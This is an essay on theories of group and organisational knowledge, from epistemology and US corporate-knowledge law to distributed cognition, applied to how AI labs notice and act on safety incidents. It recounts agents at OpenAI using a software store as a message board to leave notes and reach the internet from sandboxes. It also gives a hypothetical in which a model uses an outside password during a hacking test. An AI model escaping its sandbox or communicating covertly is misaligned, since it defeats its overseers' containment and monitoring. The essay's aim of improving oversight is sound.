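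On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes p when its members have jointly committed to letting p stand as the group's position, whether or not they privately believe it. *Science as collective knowledge* (Man Without Qualities, 2013), a blog post on Gilbert's work, explains the main argument for this. If a member flatly denies the group's position, the others are entitled to call that member to account, which would be hard to explain if the position were only a tally of opinions. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may privately doubt a rating the group has agreed on, but can't simply announce the opposite on the group's behalf. A vote can commit a group to a position few of its members hold. To count as knowledge, the position would also have to be true and well supported.

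Gilbert's account works best for committees and much less well for people who just work together. A team might spend a week dealing with agents that keep getting onto the internet without ever adopting a position, formally or informally, on whether they do. It would be absurd to conclude that the team doesn't know. *Group knowledge* (*Synthese*, 2015) argues more generally that accounts based on joint intentions fit badly with how people attribute knowledge to groups. Such accounts would also let a company count as ignorant of anything awkward if it never took a position on it.

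Alexander Bird separates group knowledge from individuals more than Gilbert does. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, he asks when scientific knowledge belongs to a community rather than to particular scientists. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, retells Bird's two main examples. Dr N publishes a result in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone forgets it. Dr Q makes a discovery but hides the results and dies without publishing them. No living person knows either result. According to Bird, science still knows what Dr N found, because any scientist can look it up, but it never knew what Dr Q found.

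Bird also requires that the group produce statements, such as scientific papers, have some way to keep false ones out, such as peer review, and use the statements to guide what it does or investigates next. An organisation therefore doesn't know everything in its files. A stored transcript that no one has examined doesn't meet these requirements, even if every employee can open it. An incident report that responders have checked and filed comes closer, if someone uses such reports. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* argues that some specialist communities in philosophy should meet Bird's standard but do not yet appear to. People who work for the same company may not meet it either.

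Jennifer Lackey, the leading critic of this view, objects that such knowledge cannot guide what the group does. She argues that it is rational to act on what one knows, and that a group can act only through its members. If all the scientists have forgotten Dr N's result, they have no reason to approve a drug that depends on it. If they approved the drug anyway, they would be right by luck. She concludes that the community does not know the result, although its members could easily find it.

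Hiller and Randall discuss another of Lackey's examples, in which the 47 members of a UN commission each enter data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this conclusion to a newspaper. No member is aware of the conclusion. If the members then voted on funding for Latino Americans, the finding would not influence their votes. Lackey concludes that a group's justified beliefs must be beliefs of at least some of its "operative members", the people responsible for what the group believes. In a corporation, these would be the board of directors.

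Defenders of Bird's view reply that the group can act on the information if it has arranged to do so. Hiller and Randall imagine that the commission decides in advance to vote according to the data. Povich imagines a trusted automatic system that finds Dr N's paper, checks it and recommends developing a drug. A scientist then approves the recommendation with a click. Koscholke offers a separate counterexample to Lackey's analysis: a group that knows something none of its members believes.

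These replies seem right for decisions that a group has automated. If a lab's monitor stops any run in which an agent reaches the internet, the lab responds to the escape before any employee hears of it, and insisting that nobody knew adds little. The replies help much less where people decide. The decision to restart an evaluation, for instance, depends on what the people making it have in mind or look up at the time. A filed report will not affect that decision unless someone reads it or has built an automated check that does. Lackey's objection is therefore serious for AI labs, where people still make many of the most important decisions.

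### How courts add employees' knowledge together

Many American laws punish a company only if it broke them knowingly or willfully, so courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch by handing a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government but failed to report these.

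The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing the whole rule. This is close to what logicians call distributed knowledge, applied to a company's entire staff.

The bank argued that the instruction allowed the jury to convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary" because large corporations split knowledge into compartments. On this view, a company cannot plead innocence by showing that no single employee had all the information. The argument is strongest where the company chose how to divide the knowledge. Customers and regulators have no say in how a bank divides its work, and without some such rule the bank could reduce its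 liability by dividing the work more finely.

The appeal judges did not have to combine what different employees knew. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because he was "a good customer". The jury could also find the bank willful if its failure to report came from flagrant organisational indifference. Unlike the bank, Murphy, another head teller and McDonough were all acquitted.

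Later courts have been more cautious. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) concerned SAIC, a company that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. The government accused SAIC of hiding conflicts of interest from its work with companies involved in that recycling, and sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The trial judge told the jury to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool", and the jury found SAIC liable.

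The D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict. It feared that a jury could turn "scraps of innocent knowledge", a phrase it took from another appeals court, into proof of fraud. SAIC could have been liable even if it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts, and even if nobody there knew about both the government contract and the other work. The judges distinguished the Bank of New England case, which they read as tracing the wrongful intent to specific employees. They also cited two earlier rulings by their court. In 1996 it had held that several employees' negligent acts don't add up to wrongful intent by the company, and in 2009 it had doubted that a company's intent to defraud could be inferred from its employees' pooled knowledge.

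Keeping staff apart doesn't necessarily protect a company. According to the D.C. Circuit, if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to show that the contractor acted with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The question then is why nobody combined what the employees knew, which is fairer than asking whether somebody could have. A company that seriously tries to compare what its employees know, and fails, is in a different position from one that never tried.

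### Did OpenAI know about the message board in June 2026?

By the end of June, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and responders had linked the board to an ExploitGym evaluation. In early July it was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Whether the company knew in June that the board existed depends on the account:

| Account | Did OpenAI know that the board existed? | Why |
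|---|---|---|
| Someone knows; distributed knowledge | Yes | The responders knew. |
| Everyone knows; common knowledge | No | The leaders apparently did not. |
| Summative, requiring most employees | Almost certainly not | There is evidence that only a few people knew. |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | Probably not | OpenAI describes no agreed position, though the responders may have had one among themselves. |
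| Bird's social knowing | Unclear | It depends on whether the responders filed what they found and whether anyone used such records. |
| Lackey's operative members | Depends on the decision | The responders knew when they considered stopping the run, but the leaders apparently did not. |
| Collective knowledge doctrine | Yes | Employees learned of the board in the course of their work. |

The existence of the board is an easy case for the doctrine because it doesn't require combining what different employees know. Under the bank case, a company counts as knowing what any one employee learns on the job. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that a jury could rely on what individual employees actually knew.

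A harder question is whether OpenAI knew that agents had used the board in both training and evaluation, about a month apart. If nobody connected the May sighting in training with the June one in an evaluation, the company had only distributed knowledge of the pattern. Under the First Circuit's approach, OpenAI would still have known of it. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the two sightings taken together would not prove that OpenAI had acted knowingly, but they could prompt questions about why the company's structure had kept them apart. On Lackey's account, OpenAI did not know. On Bird's view it probably did not know either, since there is no sign that any process at the company had produced a statement combining the two sightings.

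It is even more doubtful that OpenAI knew the board was dangerous. OpenAI says the broader implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood" when it resumed its evaluations. For the danger to be distributed knowledge, the employees' combined information would have had to rule out every world in which the board was harmless, and it probably didn't. The sightings together gave strong grounds for suspicion, but on all of these accounts knowledge requires more than that. This is a reason not to require knowledge before acting, since a lab that waited until it knew a model was dangerous would often wait too long.

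Lackey's account is the most useful for deciding how to act, as long as one names the decision. The on-call staff knew about the board when they advised on 27 June that the run could continue. For the restart on 7 July, the people who approved it needed to know. OpenAI doesn't identify them, but if they included the leaders in charge of incident response, the company had the information in June and made the July decision without it. It can then be fair to say that OpenAI knew on 27 June and did not know on 7 July, and anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to find out what happened in between.

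An organisation's responsibility depends on more than what its leaders knew. Hugging Face had no influence over who at OpenAI talked to whom, and the responders were doing a job that OpenAI had given them. Hyska (2023), reviewing Lackey's book, notes that one of its starting points is that groups can lie, and that we could not hold them responsible for lying if they had no beliefs. If only top executives' beliefs counted, a company could issue false assurances without lying, as long as its staff kept those executives uninformed. The US Congress had a similar concern when it amended the False Claims Act in 1986. A Senate report quoted by the D.C. Circuit describes the "ostrich-like conduct" of corporate officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know.

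Treating everything that employees know as the company's knowledge is too broad a test, because it treats an honest failure to connect two observations like a decision to ignore them. The D.C. Circuit's test is better suited to AI labs, since a company is responsible under it for how it organised its work as well as for what its employees knew. That test also gives executives less reason to avoid hearing bad news, although a written record of the news is still easier to use against them than a conversation.

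## The cognitive view: knowledge as information to be collected and stored

An obvious explanation for why OpenAI's leaders apparently hadn't heard about the message board by early July is that the information stayed where it was when it should have moved. This explanation fits the cognitive view of organisational knowledge, which treats knowledge as something people can pass on, file and add together. The view has four premises:

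1. Knowledge consists of representations, such as sentences, numbers and mental pictures, that describe how things are.
2. Individual people hold these representations, or stores such as files and databases do.
3. A representation survives transfer, so whoever receives it ends up with what the sender had.
4. A central person or group can gather representations from many places and combine them.

If the premises are true and an organisation still fails to know something its staff noticed, nobody passed it on, nobody kept it, or the relevant people paid no attention to it. Perhaps nobody passed on the May sighting at OpenAI. Anthropic's unread transcripts were a failure of attention. The view is attractive because each failure has a practical remedy. But some of the theorists who did most to develop it also gave reasons to doubt that knowledge can be passed on intact and that a central body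 can combine it.

### What a summary leaves behind

Lab leaders can't read every transcript, so someone has to summarize them. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) describe a side effect they call "uncertainty absorption", in which a person draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Recipients can't check the reasoning and can only decide how far to trust the sender. Whoever first summarizes the evidence therefore has considerable influence over the final decision, however junior that person is.

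It is easy to underestimate how much information can be lost even when everyone involved is honest and competent. The book's proposition about this may sound obvious. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) reports that some critics say the same of the book's propositions in general.

A hypothetical lab tests whether a new model can break into computers on a practice network. The test has 50 tasks, and the model gets one attempt at each. The lab's policy requires extra safeguards if the model solves at least 25% of them. The model solves 6. An evaluator reads the transcripts of the 44 failures and finds that in 10 of them a tool had crashed, so no model could have succeeded. In 14 others, the model was making progress when time ran out. In the remaining 20, the model failed through its own mistakes. The evaluator also notices that in one run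 the model tried a password it had found outside the practice network.

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What the author left out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and the evaluator's notes | 6 successes, 10 broken tasks, 14 unfinished runs, 20 genuine failures and one strange password | Nothing so far |
| Team summary | "The model solved 12% of tasks. Some runs hit technical or time limits, so this may be an underestimate." | How many runs the limits affected, and the password |
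| Launch memo | "Cyber capability: below threshold." | The 12%, and the warning that it may be too low |

Without the broken tasks, the model solved 6 out of 40, or 15%. If it had finished all 14 of the interrupted runs successfully, the figure would be 20 out of 40, or 50%. Four more successes would have brought it to the 25% threshold, so the lab's decision about safeguards depends on how those 14 runs would have ended. The evaluator has read them and may have a fairly good idea, but a director reading the memo has no way to know that the decision depends on them.

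Each omission was reasonable. The evaluator left out the password because the test wasn't about passwords. The memo's writer dropped the warning because nearly every test summary has one like it. But the password may have been the most important thing in the transcripts. If an infrastructure engineer had noticed an odd login that week, the two observations together would have been grounds to suspect that the model was getting out of its sandbox, but nobody could have connected them from the memo.

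Conclusions are also hard to combine once the evidence is gone. Suppose a lab's leaders start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. Three teams each find something that is three times as likely if the model has the tendency as if it doesn't. Each team, considering only its own finding, should raise the probability to 25% and can honestly report that the model probably doesn't have the tendency. But if the findings are independent of one another, then together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, which is a probability of 75%. A committee that received three reports of "probably not" would very likely feel reassured, although the evidence behind them should alarm it. (If all three teams had noticed the same thing, the right answer would still be 25%, which the committee also couldn't tell from the reports.)

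Sending all the evidence upward would not solve the problem. FABBS (2019), summarising an article by the engineering professor David Broniatowski, describes how American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes and wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein was trying to start enriching uranium. It attributes the error partly to policy makers not getting the context they needed to make sense of the details. Directors who received 50 hacking transcripts without an explanation would be in much the same position.

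A better remedy is to pass on the uncertainty along with the conclusion. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that decision-makers who don't hear how strong the evidence is have to guess. Pate-Cornell's *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management* recommends simplifying messages when appropriate but warns against presenting the most likely hypothesis as if it were certain. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012), which draws on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates, argues that analysts should aim to assess uncertainty, since they often can't eliminate it. The invented lab's memo would have needed one more line: "12% measured, but possibly up to 50% on the tasks that worked, depending on 14 unfinished runs."

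### Who works out what the information means

Even complete evidence needs somebody to interpret it. *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems* (Daft and Weick, 1984) describes three stages. In scanning, an organisation collects data. In interpretation, managers discuss the data until they roughly agree on what is going on. In learning, the organisation acts on that interpretation, and the results provide new data. Daft and Weick assume that a small group at the top interprets for the whole organisation, because information from all the parts comes together only there.

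This assumption is risky for an AI lab. Information from every team may reach the executives, but the people who can understand it often work several levels below them. Daft and Weick were writing about how companies understand markets and competitors, and they offered their predictions as hypotheses for others to test. Still, a new frontier model is a bit like an unfamiliar market, because its developers have to find out what it can do.

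Daft and Weick distinguish organisations by how actively they search for information and by whether their managers think the environment is open to analysis. This gives four modes of interpretation, each of which has a plausible counterpart at a lab:

| Mode | Active search? | Open to analysis? | Possible counterpart at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering | Yes | Yes | Staff design new tests to measure a capability they are worried about. |
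| Conditioned viewing | No | Yes | Staff run the same tests as for the previous model. |
| Enacting | Yes | No | Testers try unusual things with the model to see what happens. |
| Undirected viewing | No | No | A leader hears a rumour about the model at lunch. |

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI relied mainly on established measurements and overruled the testers who had explored the model more freely. Daft and Weick also note that many organisations respond actively only in a crisis, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach.

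One of their predictions can help a lab decide how to handle different kinds of observation. The more interpretations the data allow, the fewer fixed rules managers will use to process them, and the more rounds of discussion they will need. A lab can use a rule to compare a test score with a threshold, but several people need to discuss a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off, because no rule covers what to do with it.

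Daft and Weick also cast some doubt on the premise that knowledge describes facts that are already there. They borrow a variation on 20 questions from the physicist John Wheeler, in which the other players secretly agree not to choose a word. Each answers yes or no freely, as long as some word still fits all the answers given. The questioner eventually arrives at "clouds", but different questions would have led to a different word. The analogy only partly fits AI models. Whether a model can exploit a certain software flaw doesn't depend on whether anyone asks, but whether a strange transcript counts as a security incident, an alignment problem or a curiosity depends a lot on who asks about it and what categories they have.

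### Where an organisation keeps what it has learned

Evidence that doesn't travel upward can still be useful if somebody can find it later. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) define organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that people can use in present decisions. Theirs was the first framework to bring the subject together, according to Jasimuddin, Connell and Klein (2011), in *Understanding Organizational Memory*. As Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* explains, Walsh and Ungson do not think of this memory as one central archive. An organisation adds to it each time someone makes a decision and evaluates the consequences, and the additions end up in five kinds of store. In the invented lab, the lesson of the crashed tool could survive in any of them:

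- Individuals: the evaluator remembers that the tool crashed.
- Culture: people at the lab habitually say that first test scores are too low.
- Transformations, meaning the procedures by which work gets done: the testing checklist now includes a check for crashed tools.
- Structure: the lab has created the role of test reviewer.
- Ecology, meaning the physical workplace: evaluators sit next to the engineers who maintain the tools.

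Walsh and Ungson also count outside archives, such as former employees' recollections, among the stores. The stores differ in how much of the original observation they preserve. Someone following the checklist will catch the next crash without knowing about the first one, but only the evaluator could say whether the first crash explained a low score last spring. If the evaluator leaves, the lab may keep the check but lose the reason for it, and a later manager short of time might then delete the check.

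Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, object that Walsh and Ungson cite no empirical studies and that their list strangely omits a company's own databases and paper files. Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a large company. In one call, an employee complained that the company's eye-care insurer had no record of her. The hotline worker found in a company database that the employee was covered, asked a senior colleague what to do, vaguely remembered a similar case, rang the insurer and persuaded it to correct the problem. Even this simple call involved nine pieces of memory, in software, on scrap paper and in people's heads.

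Joan knew nothing about how the database record was created, but knowing which database to trust was enough. Ackerman and Halverson conclude that a record has to lose some of its context before other people can use it, and that each new user has to supply their own. They also found that Joan did not consult the hotline's documents, because they contained too much detail for someone who had to start answering within about a minute. A single call from one workplace is too little evidence to tell how often records fail, but it suggests that a lab could write down far more than it does now without making a busy responder better informed.

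### Putting hunches into words

Some of what staff know isn't in any document because they have never put it into words. In a 1995 book, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi call this tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. They contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can state and write down, and think organisations create new knowledge by converting one kind into the other. People acquire tacit knowledge from one another by working together (socialisation), put it into words (externalisation), connect it with other explicit knowledge (combination) and absorb explicit knowledge through practice until it becomes tacit (internalisation).

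Tsoukas (1996), in *The Firm as a Distributed Knowledge System*, summarises the five phases that Nonaka and Takeuchi propose. OpenAI's testers could have gone through them in April 2025. They would have compared their impressions of GPT-4o while using it together, then identified sycophancy as the concept that described what bothered them. They would have persuaded their managers that it mattered to the company's goals. Somebody would then have built a trial sycophancy test, and other teams would have adopted it.

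Tsoukas argues that "conversion" misdescribes this process, because tacit and explicit knowledge aren't two separate stocks. All explicit knowledge depends on a tacit component. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. After reaching 1000, the pupil continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. She says she understood the rule as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on. The teacher could give her another rule for applying the first one, but she could misunderstand that too, and the teacher would need a third. At some point the pupil has to know how to go on, and no statement can give her that knowledge.

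The result in the team summary, "The model solved 12% of tasks", has the same limitation. To understand it, a reader needs a sense of what counts as solving a task, how hard the tasks were and whether 12% is a lot. Likewise, a written definition of sycophancy doesn't give readers the testers' ability to recognise it in a conversation, and they need some of that ability to use the definition. Tsoukas does maintain, against Nonaka and Takeuchi, that people can put tacit knowledge into words if they focus their attention on it. A lab therefore has good reason to ask uneasy testers what is bothering them, as long as it doesn't treat the answer as a complete substitute for the testers. By contrast, Cowan, David and Foray propose that all knowledge could be codified, according to Tywoniak (2005) in *Knowledge in four deformation dimensions*.

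A lot of safety information is explicit enough to transfer, so a lab doesn't need to settle that dispute. A failed test, a log entry that shows an agent contacting an outside address, or a setting that gives a supposedly isolated machine internet access will mean roughly the same thing to any engineer at the company. These records do depend on tacit knowledge, as Tsoukas insists, but sender and receiver usually share it. Ackerman and Halverson found that people can reuse simple records more easily than complicated ones. The premise that knowledge survives transfer is therefore false in general, but a good approximation for simple facts passed between people with similar training.

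The cognitive view works less well for an observation whose importance depends on interpretation, especially when the observer and the reader have different jobs. The sentence "Agents are using the software store as a message board" is clear, but a security engineer and an alignment researcher may draw different conclusions from it.

### Combining knowledge without moving it

Robert Grant accepts that knowledge sits in individuals but thinks that organisations often shouldn't try to transfer it. In *Toward a Knowledge-Based Theory of the Firm* (1996), he argues that if every specialist had to learn what the others know, there would be little point in having specialists. The firm's main task is to integrate their knowledge, which means getting them to act together in a way that uses what each of them knows. He describes four mechanisms for this:

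- Rules and directives: a specialist turns knowledge into an instruction that others can follow without understanding the reasons. For example, a security engineer tells evaluators to stop any run that contacts an outside address.
- Sequencing: specialists contribute one after another, so they need little contact. An evaluator tests the model, and a safeguards team then starts from the result.
- Routines: people coordinate through a practised pattern and a few signals. An on-call team that has handled many alerts can respond to the next one with hardly a word.
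- Group problem solving and decision-making: people explain what they know to one another. This takes the most time, so Grant reserves it for unusual, complex or important tasks.

For a lab with thousands of staff and little time, this is a more realistic goal than telling everyone everything. A good rule can prevent an accident even if nobody involved understands the danger. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and a routine only the kind of problem that people have practised. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nothing in its process prompted the on-call staff of 27 June to ask other specialists what the message board meant. These quicker mechanisms work for familiar problems, but when something unfamiliar happens, a lab needs somebody to notice that it is unfamiliar and call a meeting.

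Tywoniak cites Foss's criticism that knowledge-based theories of the firm don't explain clearly how individual knowledge builds up into organisational knowledge. Grant can reply that a firm may do well without any such build-up, since it can make a product that no employee fully understands. This reply is less convincing for decisions about whether to release a model or stop training it, because a committee weighing several dangers against one another needs an overall picture, which it can't get by following a rule.

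### What the view recommends to a lab

A lab could start by passing more than the result up to decision-makers. A launch memo should also give a plausible range, the assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong, and a link to the evidence. It should name someone who has read the transcripts. Joan's very short conversation with her senior colleague told her what to ask the insurer faster than any search through documents would have.

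Someone also has to compare the evidence itself across teams, because comparing conclusions can give the wrong answer even if every team is right about its own part. This person or group needs access to the transcripts, enough technical knowledge to understand them, and time. They should also receive anything that looks odd but doesn't belong in a test report, like the password. They won't be able to read everything, so they will absorb some uncertainty too, but they should at least be able to reopen a question when a new observation makes an old detail look important.

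Attention is the hardest resource to provide. *Organization Design*, a paper guided by Simon's theory of cognitive limits, treats information systems and group problem solving as parts of a single framework for designing organisations. A lab that buys a better database but gives nobody time to discuss its contents has solved only part of the problem. It may not notice, because organisations also collect information for reasons unrelated to any decision. The blog Eight to Late (2012) discusses a paper by Martha Feldman and James March on how gathering information can signal competence. A large archive of incident reports might reassure regulators, journalists and the lab's own executives even if nobody consulted it before a launch. A lab could check whether its reports influence decisions by asking the people who approve launches when one last changed their minds.

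## The distributed-knowledge view: knowledge that no one person can survey

A launch memo contains only what somebody thought to put in it. On the cognitive view, this is a practical problem that better memos and searches can reduce. But on the distributed-knowledge view, nobody could gather all of a firm's knowledge, however good the memos, because it lies in what many people know and do. This view grew out of an argument about how to run a national economy.

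### From economies to firms

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked whether one central authority could plan an economy as well as many people making their own plans. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. People pick up this knowledge at work, and it may be worthless a week later.

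Hayek also explained why such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics. Compiling a statistic means counting different things as if they were the same, and a decision may depend on the differences. A lab's monthly count of sandbox alerts would have this defect. If the total is 40, a director can't tell whether all 40 came from a misconfigured job or whether one came from an agent gaining administrator rights.

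His answer was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who still needs to know something about what is happening elsewhere. In a market, he learns this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, the people who use it need to know only that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Nobody surveys the whole market, but people's views of it overlap enough for the news to spread.

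Hayek argued that knowledge is dispersed among many people and that prices help them coordinate. The first claim fits an AI lab better than the second, because a lab has no internal price for risk. When an agent does something strange in one team's training run, other teams don't see a price change. A lab that wants its employees to see some of what their colleagues see therefore has to arrange it deliberately.

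Tsoukas applies Hayek's argument to firms, while acknowledging that people design firms in a way they don't design societies. He divides what an employee knows into three components. Role expectations are what bosses, colleagues and outside contacts expect of someone in that job. Dispositions are habits of perceiving and thinking that the employee acquired earlier, at home, at school or in other jobs. Local knowledge is what the employee knows about the particular situation at hand. An evaluator at a lab may know that the job is to run the tests and report a score, have a former hacker's habit of looking for ways to abuse a system, and know that one of the tools crashed on Tuesday.

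The firm has some control over role expectations, but very little over the dispositions that employees bring with them or over local situations, which nobody can fully describe in advance. The three often conflict, and the employee has to use judgement to reconcile them. Tsoukas takes his example from Julian Orr's study of photocopier repair technicians. The repair manual covers the machine, but a technician also has to find out how the customer has been using it, keep the customer's trust and protect a reputation among other technicians. The people who wrote the manual could not have predicted which of these would matter on a given visit.

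Tsoukas therefore calls firms "decentered", meaning that there is no position from which anyone could see everything the firm knows. A decentered firm can still have powerful executives, but Tsoukas thinks that more effort would not give them a complete view. To Hayek's point that knowledge is too scattered for a planner to collect, Tsoukas adds that a firm's knowledge keeps changing as people act, and that nobody can list beforehand what the firm will need to know.

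He illustrates this with the Post-it note. Arthur Fry, a chemist at 3M, sang in a church choir and wanted a bookmark for his hymn book that would stick but come off easily. 3M encouraged its chemists to pursue their own ideas, and Fry developed one. No inventory of 3M's useful knowledge would have included his need for a better bookmark. The example shows that unplanned knowledge can matter a great deal, but not how often it does, since people don't tell stories about chemists whose hobbies didn't lead to a product.

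### How a crew works without an overview

Better evidence comes from people who watched groups at work. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) described navigation on the bridge of the USS Palau, a pseudonym for one of the ships he studied. He treated the navigation team as a system that computes, and asked what it could do that its members could not do alone. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition.

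*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the navigation procedure for entering or leaving a harbour, which takes up to ten people and is usually repeated every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescopic device and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them down and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the three lines form a small triangle that contains the ship's position. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and senior navigators compare everything with radar and other instruments before giving orders to the helmsman.

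The sailors who take the bearings need to know almost nothing about the chart, and no member of the team knows everything that is happening at any one moment. But the plotter can see the ship's position on the chart, so Hiller and Randall's description of a crew in which no member knows the ship's location seems too strong. No one has an overview of all the work that goes into finding the position, but the crew can steer without one.

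The procedure also exposes mistakes. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them at work. The teams made surprisingly many errors but caught virtually all of them before the errors left the team. According to Seifert and Hutchins, a person can catch an error only with access to it, enough knowledge to recognise it, attention, and a perspective from which it looks wrong. To a sailor reading a scale, a wrong bearing is three digits like any others. But the plotter has to turn it into a direction, and the error makes the triangle visibly larger. Two lines would be enough to fix a position, so the third is largely a check.

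The Navy's career path also helps, apparently by accident. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so whoever receives a bad bearing has taken bearings too and can guess what went wrong. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, stresses that this overlap in knowledge keeps the team working when one part of it fails. A lab that hires specialists straight into senior jobs doesn't get this overlap. A head of incident response who has never had the job of reading transcripts may not recognise what is odd about one.

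Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches how well the others do them. The others may make more mistakes without the evaluator's help with the calculations, but the team catches more of the mistakes it makes. A lab could give someone the same role during a large evaluation, with access to the transcripts, network alerts and test results but no responsibility for finishing the test on time.

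The most striking evidence for the distributed-knowledge view is a case in Hutchins's *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), in which a ship lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a chaotic period of trying things out, the team settled into a stable new way of working that a good designer might have chosen. Some of the new division of labour was deliberate, but much of it arose as each sailor adapted to what seemed necessary from where he stood. The team was using the solution before any member understood it.

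One incident can't show how often this works, and labs usually can't discover mistakes as quickly as a ship's navigation team can. The team's next fix may reveal an error within three minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents posted on their message board for about two weeks before any team is known to have noticed. People who adapt to local demands can solve a problem nobody has fully understood if mistakes show up quickly, but otherwise they may adapt comfortably to an arrangement that is going wrong.

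Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, where many people must launch and land planes in a small space with almost no accidents. The ship they studied was an organisation of 6,000 people, according to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*, a podcast interview with its commanding officer. They explain its reliability by a "collective mind", which for them is a way of acting rather than a store of knowledge. It has three elements:

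- Contributing: people carry out their own tasks.
- Representing: they understand that those tasks are part of a system of connected actions by themselves and others.
- Subordinating: they fit what they do to what that system needs.

Weick and Roberts call it heedful interrelating when people contribute, represent and subordinate with care and attention to one another. An evaluator contributes when she runs a test and files the score. She represents when she also thinks about what the safeguards team will do with the score. If some of the test's tasks crash, she subordinates her own work by missing her deadline so she can rerun them, because the safeguards team would otherwise rely on a score that is too low. She can do all of this without anyone at the centre knowing about the crash.

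The approach may also help when people leave. Discussing the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire, which killed 13 firefighters in Montana, Weick suggests that people who can picture the whole group at work can take over a role someone else has left.

Weick and Roberts describe careful teamwork well, but give labs only weak evidence of how much it would achieve. Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*, a summary of their article, notes that they developed the idea to explain organisations that were already very reliable, with aircraft carriers as the example. Equally careful organisations may have had accidents for other reasons. Carrier crews also repeat similar operations day after day, whereas each new frontier model may do things nobody at the lab has seen before.

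### Does the argument rule out a useful central picture?

Hayek's and Tsoukas's ideas suggest an argument that a lab's central picture of what its staff know will always lack things that may turn out to matter. Relevant knowledge is local, nobody can specify in advance which parts of it will matter, and reporting systems carry only what someone has specified.

Relevant knowledge is less local in an AI lab than in most businesses. Much of what an agent does is recorded in transcripts or logs, which anyone with access can read from anywhere. OpenAI was able to review millions of runs after the breach. The knowledge that remains local is mostly a sense of what is normal. An engineer who looks at the same network every day can tell from a log that today's traffic is strange, but a newcomer reading the same log would miss it.

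Tsoukas supports the claim about specifying things in advance by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that predicting an event would require first saying accurately what data the prediction needs, which is impossible. The claim is convincing for details. In early 2026 few people would have designed an incident form with a box for agents leaving notes in a software store. But a lab could easily have specified the broader category of agents reaching the internet from a sandbox. Labs can foresee much of what matters at this broader level.

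The claim about reporting systems holds for dashboards and forms with fixed boxes, but not for phone calls or forms that ask whether anything else seemed odd. Open questions give the centre more of the facts. But if thousands of employees answer them, someone there has to decide which answers are important without the local knowledge that led people to write them, and may miss some that matter.

With these qualifications, the argument shows that no one can have a complete picture. A central picture can still be useful, because no decision requires a complete one. In Hayek's own example, the price of tin leaves out nearly everything about the tin market but is still good enough for deciding how much tin to use. Knowing that agents had used the software store since May, both to exchange notes and to reach the internet, would have helped a great deal in deciding whether to restart evaluations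 on 7 July.

A defender of the distributed-knowledge view could reply that those two facts are easy to pick out in hindsight, but on 6 July they were among thousands of things employees knew, and nobody had marked them as important. This is a good reply, and it means a lab can never be certain that its picture is good enough for the decision at hand. It can still look for signs that the picture is bad, as the plotter does with the third line. Before a restart, for example, the lab could separately ask the people who run the network, the people who read transcripts and the people who run the evaluation what has been going wrong. If their accounts don't fit together, somebody has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing has been missed, because all three groups could have missed the same thing.

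### Knowing whom to ask

A middle position is that nobody needs all the facts as long as people know who has them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed this idea, called transactive memory, in 1985 to describe couples and other close groups. One partner may remember the family's birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing. Each can get both sets of facts by knowing what to ask the other.

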